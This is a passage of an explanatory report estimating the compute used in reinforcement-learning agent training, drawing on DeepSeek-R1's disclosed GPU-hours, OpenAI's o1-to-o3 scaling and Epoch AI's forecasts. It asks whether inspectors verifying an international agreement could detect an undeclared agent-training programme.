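# How much compute reinforcement-learning agent training uses, and whether a frontier developer could hide it

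## Reinforcement-learning agent training and how its compute is counted

Reinforcement-learning agent training is the stage of AI development in which a language model that can already write text learns to carry out long tasks on its own, using software tools and reacting to what they return. It runs on the same chips as every other stage of building and selling a model. In 2024 it used a few per cent as much compute as the first stage of training, then the largest; by 2026 some developers put it level with that stage or ahead of it. This growth matters for whether inspectors could tell from compute use that a developer was breaking a rule that allowed AI tools but barred the training of autonomous agents.

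*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes the strictest legal liability for systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. A system that lacks one of the three, such as a capable general model that can hardly act by itself, would face lighter duties. The chapter also proposes that developers report the total number of arithmetic operations for any model that used more than 10²⁵. But this total doesn't show what the computing was for. A passive assistant and an autonomous agent can come from the same base model and differ only in a later stage of training.

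In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed ways one state could verify another's AI development. They focused on limits to the size of pre-training runs, but noted that future agreements might have to address post-training or inference instead. They also thought it hard to tell what chips are doing from external signs such as power draw, at least when the owner is a well-resourced state trying to mislead. One alternative is compute accounting, in which a developer shows that its verified workloads account for nearly all of its chips' computing capacity. Whether this would reveal an undeclared agent programme depends on the programme's size relative to the fleet's total capacity and to the accounting error. That size therefore has to be estimated first, and the estimate depends a good deal on the unit used to measure compute.

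### One step of training

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text. The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large corpus from the tokens before it, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi used 30 trillion tokens for its largest model. The result of pre-training is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to hold a conversation or use tools.

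Post-training is everything after pre-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and goes on to reinforcement learning. Developers draw the line between pre-training and post-training differently. Xiaomi puts a "mid-training" stage between them, with agent transcripts in the data, and other developers count continued pre-training as part of post-training. This choice alone can change the ratio of post-training to pre-training compute by a fair amount.

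*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) explains the reinforcement-learning loop using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The model receives a task and makes anywhere from a few to hundreds of separate attempts at it, called rollouts. A grader then scores each rollout. For mathematics or code, the grader can be a simple program that checks the answer or runs tests. For less clear-cut work, another language model judges the attempt against a written rubric. The training software then changes the model's parameters to make the rollouts that scored better than the rest of their group more probable, and the updated model makes the next batch of attempts.

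For a single parameter update, Xiaomi's team runs 16 rollouts on each of 1,568 tasks. That is about 25,000 rollouts, averaging between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens each, for a total of 2.7–3.7 billion tokens.

Not every rollout is used in an update. If all the attempts in a group pass, or all fail, there are no better and worse attempts to compare, so Xiaomi's team filters the group out. Other teams keep launching attempts until they have enough groups with mixed results. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of rollouts in some steps reached 5.7 times the batch size the user had set. Counting only the tokens in the updates leaves out these extra rollouts.

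### Why agent tasks cost more, and why most of the work looks like inference

An agent task takes many turns, whereas a mathematics question takes one answer, possibly a long one. At each turn the model issues an action, software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier system from the same group at HKUST and Alibaba, reports 30–50 turns for software-engineering tasks and 5–30 for web-shopping tasks. The model has to read the history, which grows with each turn. In the ROSE tests, tokens that the model read made up 77% of the total for an 8-billion-parameter model and 86% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

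Agent training also includes time waiting for tools and environments. According to *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), each turn alternates between generation on the GPU and a tool call that can stall for seconds, so a system that ran its rollouts one by one would leave the chip idle during every call. *RollArt* reports timings for a small model learning software engineering on 32 Nvidia H800 chips. The average step took 366 seconds, of which generation took 54%, the parameter update 23%, and starting the environments (the isolated software workspaces in which the agent acts) 15%. When environments failed to start properly, the average rose to 513 seconds. In the team's production runs, such failures occurred about once every ten steps.

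Rollouts also finish at very different times. *Heddle* (2026) reports that the slowest agent rollout in a batch took more than four times as long as the median. If a system waits for the whole batch, the other chips sit idle until that rollout ends. *TIDE* (2026) puts the combined loss from idle and underused chips at 17–40% of the GPU-hours in each step. Its tasks were database queries and mathematics, which are shorter than most agent work, so the loss could exceed 40% on longer tasks.

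The reward also carries little information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a long task graded only pass or fail gives the model less than one bit of information per million tokens generated. This is an upper limit on what the model could learn from the result, and the limit per token falls as tasks get longer.

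Generating a rollout is inference. The model takes in text and produces more with its parameters fixed, just as it does for a customer, and only the destination of the output differs. Gao and colleagues describe generating rollouts and serving customers as "both inference workloads", and their ROSE system runs rollouts on GPUs that are serving a different model at the same time. In their measurements, rollouts took over 70% of training time. In Xiaomi's cost figures, rollouts and grading together make up a little over half of the total. An inspector who could separate training from inference perfectly would therefore still classify half or more of a typical agent run as inference.

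### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as an addition or a multiplication. Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, gives the usual approximation for training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The factor of six combines the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, the model turns its input into a prediction, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change. It takes about twice as much compute because, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, every layer needs two further calculations of roughly the same size. For models that use only some of their parameters on any one token, only those active parameters count. Xiaomi's largest model has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, so its 30 trillion tokens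 of pre-training come to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In reinforcement learning, generating a token takes a forward pass (2 FLOP per active parameter) and training on it takes another 6, for a total of 8 for each token used in an update. Discarded rollouts add 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and a language-model grader adds its own inference compute. By this count, one of Xiaomi's training steps uses around 10²¹ FLOP. The count leaves out the part of attention whose compute per token rises with the length of the text, which is a bigger omission for a 100,000-token rollout than for a short document.

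A GPU-hour is one AI chip occupied for one hour, whatever it computes in that hour. Utilisation connects the two units. It is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into useful model computation, and it stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into money like this:

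cost = FLOP ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × 3600) × price per GPU-hour

The terms before the price give the number of GPU-hours; 3600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu use a price of $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour and a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which holds for the Nvidia H100 and its export version, the H800. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s needs about 940,000 GPU-hours at 30% utilisation and about 2.8 million, three times as many, at 10%. The table adds other utilisation rates, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

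| Utilisation | GPU-hours for 10²⁴ FLOP | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Days on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.94 million | $1.9 million | 4 |
| 20% | 1.4 million | $2.8 million | 6 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | 12 |
| 5% | 5.6 million | $11 million | 23 |
| 1% | 28 million | $56 million | 117 |

It is quite uncertain which row applies to agent training. In their analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5–20%, but their appendix gives 1–10%. The midpoints of these two ranges on a logarithmic scale are 10% and about 3%, so using the appendix's range instead of the main text's roughly triples the GPU-hours estimated from a known FLOP count.

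Official examples do not settle it either. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include an example of a model that trained for 370,000 H100-hours and used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 49% of the chips' peak. A reinforcement-learning run with the same GPU-hours at 10% utilisation would have used only about a fifth as many FLOP.

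Better engineering can also reduce a developer's GPU-hours by a third with no less training. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) reports that letting each environment proceed at its own pace, instead of keeping the whole batch synchronized, cut training time from 10.22 to 8.32 hours on software tasks and from 13.37 to 8.44 hours on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

Some papers use "utilisation" in a different sense. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) reports an average of 93.2% for its own training framework against 45.2% for a common alternative, but these percentages measure how continuously the chips were busy. They do not belong in the formula above, because a chip can be busy for the whole hour and still do a tenth of its peak arithmetic.

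The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses the computing power of mixed chips as the number of H100s that would match it. It is useful for adding up fleets but less reliable for rollouts. The H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has a peak rate of about 0.15 H100e but faster memory than the H800. Memory speed usually limits how fast a model can write long answers. RollArt (Gao et al.) compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On mathematics problems with long answers, the H20s finished in 49–79% of the time the H800s took, despite having less than half the peak computing power. On a game with many turns, where the model mostly reads, the H800s were up to twice as fast. A count in H100e can therefore understate or overstate how much agent training a fleet of H20s could do, depending on the tasks.

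Dollar figures add the price of a chip-hour to all these uncertainties. They are still often the only figures that a developer publishes.

### Three different comparisons

People who ask how big reinforcement learning has become may mean any of three ratios, which can differ by a factor of forty.

The most familiar ratio compares the compute used for reinforcement learning with that used for the same model's pre-training run. In this report, "parity" means that the two are equal, which depends on the unit. If they take equal GPU-hours, and utilisation is in the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges, reinforcement learning has done about 44% as much arithmetic as pre-training by their main text and about 14% by their appendix. The ratio also depends on which activities are counted. Failed runs, discarded rollouts and graders can all be included or left out. According to *Practical Principles for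 AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), only one earlier set of guidelines for such counts was openly available, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the question of which activities to count remained open. Developers can also keep training a released model, so one pre-training run may be followed by several rounds of reinforcement learning.

Even a carefully calculated ratio of this kind would not show how much of a model's ability came from each stage. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that different training techniques produce different amounts of capability from the same compute, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists the effect of post-training FLOP as an open uncertainty.

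A second ratio divides reinforcement-learning compute by all R&D compute, which includes experiments, data generation and models that are never released. This denominator is much larger. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models took only about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024. The third ratio divides reinforcement-learning compute by the compute of the whole chip fleet, including the chips that serve customers.

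A hypothetical developer uses 100 units of GPU-hours on pre-training and another 100 on reinforcement learning, so its final run totals 200 units. If that is a tenth of its R&D compute, R&D uses 2,000 units, and if R&D takes half the fleet's compute, the fleet supplies 4,000 units in the year. Reinforcement learning then equals 100% of pre-training compute, 5% of R&D compute and 2.5% of the fleet's compute for the year.

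For inspectors, the relevant denominator is the developer's whole fleet, because an undeclared programme could use any of its chips. The share also depends on the period measured. If the hypothetical developer does all its reinforcement learning in one month, the run uses 2.5% of the fleet's capacity for the year but 30% of its capacity for that month.

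## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning at about 5% of pre-training

Most frontier developers publish little about how they train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. DeepSeek is the main exception, having published GPU-hours for its V3 model and for the reinforcement learning that led from V3 to R1. Both figures refer to the same type of chip, so calculating their ratio requires no guesses about utilisation or prices.

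V3 has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours. Training the model to handle longer text took another 119,000 and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. V3's own post-training was less than 0.2% of the total.

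### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without the usual supervised fine-tuning first. The tasks were mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the run lasted 10,400 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts. Attempts could be up to 32,768 tokens long for the first 8,200 updates and 65,536 after that. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

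R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model rather than continuing from R1-Zero, and fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, some of them cleaned-up R1-Zero outputs. It then applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next, DeepSeek generated many new solutions, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples. A final round of reinforcement learning, lasting 1,700 updates, trained for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

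Very little of this was agent training. The team wrote that it still had very limited reinforcement-learning data for software engineering. The results are consistent with that, since R1 improved on V3 much less in software engineering than in maths. Its score rose from 39.2% to 79.8% on AIME, a maths competition, but only from 42.0% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The 5% figure is for teaching a model to reason, and agent training also requires many turns, tools and environments.

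### What the training cost

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not say how much compute the reinforcement learning had used. It published a table of the figures in September 2025, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*, and the current version of *DeepSeek-R1* contains the same table. The last column below compares each item with V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours.

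| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Relative to V3's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.6% |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.3% |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours, which gives the 101,000 GPU-hours in the table. It then trained R1 on the same 512 chips for roughly 80 hours. Some reports give the number of chips as 648, but that would bring R1-Zero's total to 128,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek writes the number as "64*8", which becomes 648 if a copy loses the asterisk.

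A Reuters story carried by CTV News mentions only these 80 hours alongside the $294,000. But 80 hours on 512 chips costs $82,000, and most of the $294,000 was spent on R1-Zero.

Whether to include R1-Zero in the total is a matter of judgement. Without it, the share falls to 1.6%. But R1-Zero supplied training data for R1, and DeepSeek learned from it that the method worked at this scale, so 5% is the better measure of the compute it took to get from V3 to R1.

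Even the full total leaves out DeepSeek's earlier tests of its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used A100 chips and for which it gives no hours. (According to CTV News, DeepSeek had not previously acknowledged owning A100s.) Such preparation can take a considerable share of the compute used for reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model, explains that the developers ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, because the theory is less developed than for pre-training and they had to find good settings by experiment.

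### Why an outside estimate missed

Soon after R1's release, Ege Erdil estimated the cost for Epoch AI from what DeepSeek had published by then. In simplified form, his calculation was:

RL FLOP = updates × questions × attempts per question × tokens per attempt × active parameters × 8

The factor of 8 covers generating each token and training on it, with an allowance for V3's unusually compute-heavy attention. Erdil used charts in the paper to get the number of updates, about 8,000, and the average length of an attempt, about 4,000 tokens. The paper did not state the batch size at the time, so he used the one from earlier DeepSeek work, 1,024 questions with 64 attempts at each. This gave 2 trillion tokens and 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. He estimated the cost at about $1 million, assuming the same utilisation as in V3's pre-training, about 23% of the chips' peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic.

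That figure was for R1-Zero alone. Erdil kept $1 million as his estimate for all of R1's training on top of V3 because he thought it was about equally likely to be too high or too low. A later Epoch AI survey of reasoning models estimated that the reinforcement learning cost about 20% as much as V3's pre-training.

| | Erdil's estimate | R1-Zero as disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per update | 65,536 | 512 |
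| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Attempts in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Tokens generated | 2 trillion | 0.2 trillion at most |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |

The estimated dollar cost of R1 as a whole was 3.4 times too high. The estimated number of attempts was about 100 times too high, but a second error offset most of this in the dollar figure. If R1-Zero's attempts did average 4,000 tokens, the run used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1% of what the chips could have done at peak. If every attempt had run to the length limit, the share would be about 11%, plus the compute for attention over such long answers. The true share is probably towards the low end of this range, because most attempts stopped well short of the limit.

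Erdil calculated that utilisation would have to fall to about 5% for the reinforcement learning to cost as much as pre-training, and he judged that unrealistic. Utilisation probably did fall that far, but the run still cost little because its batches were small. R1-Zero used 3.6% as many GPU-hours as V3 but, because utilisation was so low, probably well under 2% as many FLOP.

Erdil also made two cross-checks. One multiplied his 2 trillion tokens by DeepSeek's prices to customers, which gave $600,000 to $2.2 million. It used the same token count as the estimate it seemed to support, so it had the same error. For the other, he calculated that generating the attempts at the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 would take seven to eight days, and the run took just over eight. The match was partly luck, since DeepSeek generated attempts in rounds of 8,192, enough for 16 updates at a time. Still,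 duration depends mostly on the length of the answers and the number of rounds, while the number of chips depends on how many answers the model writes at once. Erdil had V3's cluster of 2,048 chips in mind, and DeepSeek used a quarter of that.

Pre-training is much easier to estimate from outside. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a general formula to V3 and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about 10% of the reported figure. The formula's main inputs are the sizes of the model and its training corpus, both of which DeepSeek had published. For reinforcement learning, an outsider also needs the batch size, the length of the attempts and the utilisation, and an estimate of any of these can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

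Erdil called the batch size his biggest source of uncertainty, but his example was a twofold error. Although one case can't establish a typical error, this one suggests treating any outside estimate of reinforcement learning compute as uncertain by at least a factor of three or four in GPU-hours, and by much more in FLOP, when the developer has not disclosed its batch sizes.

### Models that learned from other models' reasoning

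The survey by Epoch AI also covers two early models with much smaller shares. One is Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which used 140,000 H100-hours for reinforcement learning, almost the same number of chip-hours as R1. But Nvidia developed it from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pre-training took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 12 times as much as V3's. Assuming 30% utilisation, Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning used 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 0.4% of the pre-training compute. If utilisation was as low as it seems to have been for R1-Zero, the share was even smaller.

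Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, had hardly any reinforcement learning. Its run had 90 updates of 512 attempts each, compared with 10,400 updates of the same size for R1-Zero. At roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt, this comes to 460 million tokens and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of its pre-training compute.

Both models still did well on reasoning benchmarks, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra's scores were comparable to R1's. Before the reinforcement learning, Nvidia had fine-tuned its model on reasoning generated by R1, and Microsoft had used reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini.

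This saves compute because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces. A base model fails most of its early attempts at hard problems, and each attempt yields only one score. A worked solution from a stronger model gives it a target to imitate at every token and shows it how to check a step or abandon a bad approach. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the model can solve many of the problems, so more groups of attempts contain the mix of successes and failures that the algorithm needs.

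Fine-tuning of this kind also takes little compute. Erdil estimated that R1's 800,000 examples contained about 6.4 billion tokens, or 0.04% as many as V3's pre-training used. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same examples and reports that they reasoned better than the standard versions of the models it started from.

A reinforcement-learning stage can therefore be small because the model learned much of its ability from another model, whose training compute is counted separately. This happened to a small extent at DeepSeek, where V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training included learning from an earlier model in the R1 series. A developer that already has a strong reasoning model to learn from could use fewer than R1's 147,000 GPU-hours.

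In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that spending on the reinforcement-learning stage was "small for all players". He wrote that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. R1's $294,000 falls between $100,000 and $1 million, although Epoch AI notes that he may have meant those figures as hypothetical. By January 2025 OpenAI had announced o3, which it trained with ten times as much compute as o1.

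### DeepSeek after R1

By the end of 2025, DeepSeek's own share had nearly doubled, and it may have grown more. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost, but elsewhere gives the same figure for reinforcement learning alone, so it is unclear whether the budget includes fine-tuning. The paper doesn't give GPU-hours, but if "pre-training" means V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours, the budget was over 266,000, at least 1.8 times R1's total.

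By then much of the work was agent training. DeepSeek assembled about 85,000 agent tasks, including about 50,000 that involved searching the web and 25,000 that involved fixing software. It used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in six domains, three of them for agents. It then trained a single model on the specialists' output and put that model through thousands more reinforcement learning updates. DeepSeek reported that performance kept improving as the compute budget grew, and it expected more compute to help further.

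There is no comparable figure for the next generation, because the chapters on pre-training and post-training in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give neither GPU-hours nor the share that went to reinforcement learning. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times V3's.

The share would also be harder to define. DeepSeek again trained specialist models with reinforcement learning, but replaced the final joint round with on-policy distillation. In this method, the combined model attempts tasks itself, and more than ten specialists supply the probabilities they would have given to each possible next token. The combined model then adjusts its probabilities towards theirs. Like reinforcement learning, this involves rollouts and parameter updates, but it uses the specialists' probabilities instead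 of a score, so a developer could reasonably count it as reinforcement learning or not.

The scale of the supporting systems suggests that agent training had grown. DeepSeek reports that a single cluster manages hundreds of thousands of agent environments at once. Post-training also continued after the preview release. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that a new round of fine-tuning lifted the smaller V4-Flash, with its architecture unchanged, above V4-Pro on independent tests.

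## OpenAI from o1 to the runs paused in 2026

OpenAI brought reasoning models to wide attention with o1 in 2024, but it has disclosed much less than DeepSeek about the compute used to train them. Outsiders have one ratio from a chart, estimates based on that ratio, and a series of announcements from August 2026 onward about training runs that OpenAI stopped and in some cases restarted.

### The tenfold increase from o1 to o3

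The ratio comes from OpenAI's livestream launching o3 in April 2025. A chart plotted accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute for successive versions of o1 and o3. The final o3 had ten times the compute of the final o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis covered, and whether it included pre-training matters a good deal.

Epoch AI thinks the axis almost certainly showed reinforcement learning compute alone, for two reasons. First, the earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME. Frontier models struggled with AIME until late 2024, so a model with that little total compute, including pre-training, would have solved almost nothing. Second, a total-compute axis would imply that OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 on top of barely started pre-training runs, which would be odd.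 If the axis showed only reinforcement learning, the points would be the same model at different stages of one run, as one would expect.

This reading is convincing, but it gives no absolute size. Nor do outsiders know whether OpenAI's count includes graders, discarded rollouts or failed runs.

The starting point matters because a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes little extra compute when the initial amount is small, but a lot when it is already large. The table starts from the illustrative assumption that o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its base model's pre-training.

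| Reinforcement learning relative to pre-training | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Increase in the total over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | n/a |
| 10% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 450% |

On these numbers, OpenAI could have increased reinforcement-learning compute tenfold from o1 to o3 with only 9% more total training compute. Two steps later, another tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5.

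### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

In May 2025 Epoch AI used this reasoning to forecast when the fast growth would have to end. OpenAI released o3 about four months after o1, so if similar jumps continued, reinforcement-learning compute would grow tenfold every three to five months. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold in a year. Total compute for the largest training runs was above 10²⁶ FLOP and growing only about fourfold a year.

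Epoch AI had no figure from OpenAI for the starting point, so it used Erdil's estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, whose benchmark scores were close to o1's. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take an increase of about 170 times, or a little over two tenfold steps, so reinforcement learning would catch up with the overall frontier within about a year, perhaps by 2026. After that, its compute could grow no faster than total training compute, which grows roughly fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might also slow.

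Epoch AI cautioned that developers might run out of suitable problems before they ran out of chips, and that training on mathematics and code might not carry over to less clear-cut work. But it also said that progress could stay fast even after compute growth slowed, if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains so far.

DeepSeek's later disclosure lowers the starting point, by an amount that depends on whether compute is measured in FLOP or dollars. If R1-Zero used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred times less than Erdil estimated, the gap was more than 10,000-fold, and closing it at the assumed pace would take 13–21 months instead of 7–11. In dollars, Erdil's estimate was only 3.4 times too high, which adds about two months. The dollar comparison is probably the better guide to when growth must slow, because developers are limited by chips and money, and low utilisation uses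 up more of both.

### GPT-5 and the shared base model

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first big release after the forecast. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI argued that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which was released earlier that year. Earlier whole-number generations of GPT had each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

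Until about September 2024, most language models had around a hundred times as much pre-training as post-training. With new reasoning methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pre-training, at a small fraction of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning-focused post-training match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training. These figures are rough because the data are limited and the saving differs between benchmarks.

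The new methods allowed OpenAI to use less compute, but it could instead have applied them to GPT-4.5, or kept training a smaller model until the total matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time. Rollouts take longer and cost more on a larger model, the developer has to run many experiments to find settings that work, and good tasks take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding. OpenAI probably took post-training on a smaller model as far as it could before the release. Only the final run used less compute. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

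In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and that for 18 months all the gains in its flagship models came from post-training. OpenAI has not disclosed this itself, but the claim fits the other evidence. If o1 and o3 share a base, the tenfold difference on OpenAI's chart can hardly come from pre-training, and a GPT-5 built on GPT-4o's base would naturally have used less compute than GPT-4.5. If the claim is right, an inspector who watched only for new pre-training runs would have missed the post-training that separated GPT-5 from o1.

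### What became of the forecast

Growth in reinforcement-learning compute must have slowed by now. If o3's reinforcement learning cost $3 million, ten times R1's, then tenfold growth every four months from o3's release in April 2025 would have brought the cost to $30 billion by August 2026. That is more than three times OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for all of 2025.

The other half of the forecast, that reinforcement learning would reach the scale of the largest training runs by about 2026, has come true for some developers at most. xAI claimed as early as July 2025 that it used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. But in January 2026 Kourabi and Patel, also working from outside the companies, estimated that post-training used around 5% as much compute as pre-training for Alibaba's Qwen models, and under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. They thought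 Google had raised the share for Gemini 3 but still used little compared with other developers. DeepSeek itself reported more than 10% for V3.2.

There is no published figure for reinforcement learning's share of OpenAI's training compute. However, Epoch AI correctly predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs with GPT-6. It reasoned that post-training was growing so fast that tripling it would soon mean nearly tripling the whole training budget. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Reinforcement learning may have become a large part of the total, but a return to bigger pre-training runs would explain the larger run just as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets" on both.

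### How much capability the extra compute buys

Whether developers keep scaling reinforcement learning once it becomes expensive depends on how much it improves their models. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues that it improves them rather little for the compute it uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his case before disputing it. His main evidence is a pair of graphs from OpenAI's original announcement of o1. Both plot AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, over roughly a hundredfold range. One varies the compute o1 uses to answer, and the other varies the compute used for its reinforcement learning.

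With a hundred times more inference, accuracy rises from about 20% to about 80%. With a hundred times more reinforcement learning, it rises only from about 33% to about 66%, so the slope is roughly half as steep. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take twice as many tenfold steps, four instead of two. In general:

increase in reinforcement learning needed = (increase in inference with the same effect)²

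Tripling inference then has about the same effect as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and a hundredfold increase in inference has the same effect as a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord found the same pattern in o3's training curve and in comparisons of o1 with o3 and of o3 with GPT-5. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning it used to train that model.

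Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer answers. The developer pays for training only once, but pays for the extra length every time a customer uses the model.

An earlier essay by Ord, for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests a reason for the poor returns. Late in pre-training, a model can still learn about 3 bits from each token it predicts. Per unit of compute, that is around a million times more than it gets from a pass-or-fail grade on a long task. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they train on but improves them less in other subjects than pre-training did. He adds that graders can give partial credit, and that knowing whether an attempt succeeded may be far more useful than knowing the next word of a careless internet comment.

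Epoch AI accepted much of this in its February 2026 reply. It agreed that when a model can solve a task by thinking for longer, extra inference is often the cheaper way to solve it, and that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely through longer outputs. It disputed the size of the effect and how long the extra cost lasts.

Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, that the slopes come from a handful of points, and that details outsiders can't see can change such trends. It also thought that training had probably become more efficient since o3. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a tiny part of the budget, and much of the later effort went into new kinds of task instead of more training on mathematics and code.

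On duration, it estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold over those eight months.

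Epoch AI is right that the graphs contain too little data to support a general law. But its claim about efficiency is also an inference, and neither Epoch AI nor Ord had a training curve from OpenAI newer than o3's. The disagreement affects how large an agent programme must be. If Ord's ratio still holds, a developer needs a hundred times more reinforcement learning to get the benefit of ten times more inference, and a programme that delivers clear gains soon takes up a noticeable share of the developer's fleet. If the slope has doubled since o1, ten times more reinforcement learning would be enough.

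### ScaleRL: a curve that predicted its own continuation

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best public measurements of how reinforcement learning results change with compute. The researchers, from Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to compare training methods and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, almost exactly as many as R1-Zero, but it used much faster chips and trained a far smaller model, with 8 billion parameters.

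The model trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The team held back 1,000 problems and measured the pass rate on them every 100 updates, with 16 attempts at each problem. They then fitted this curve:

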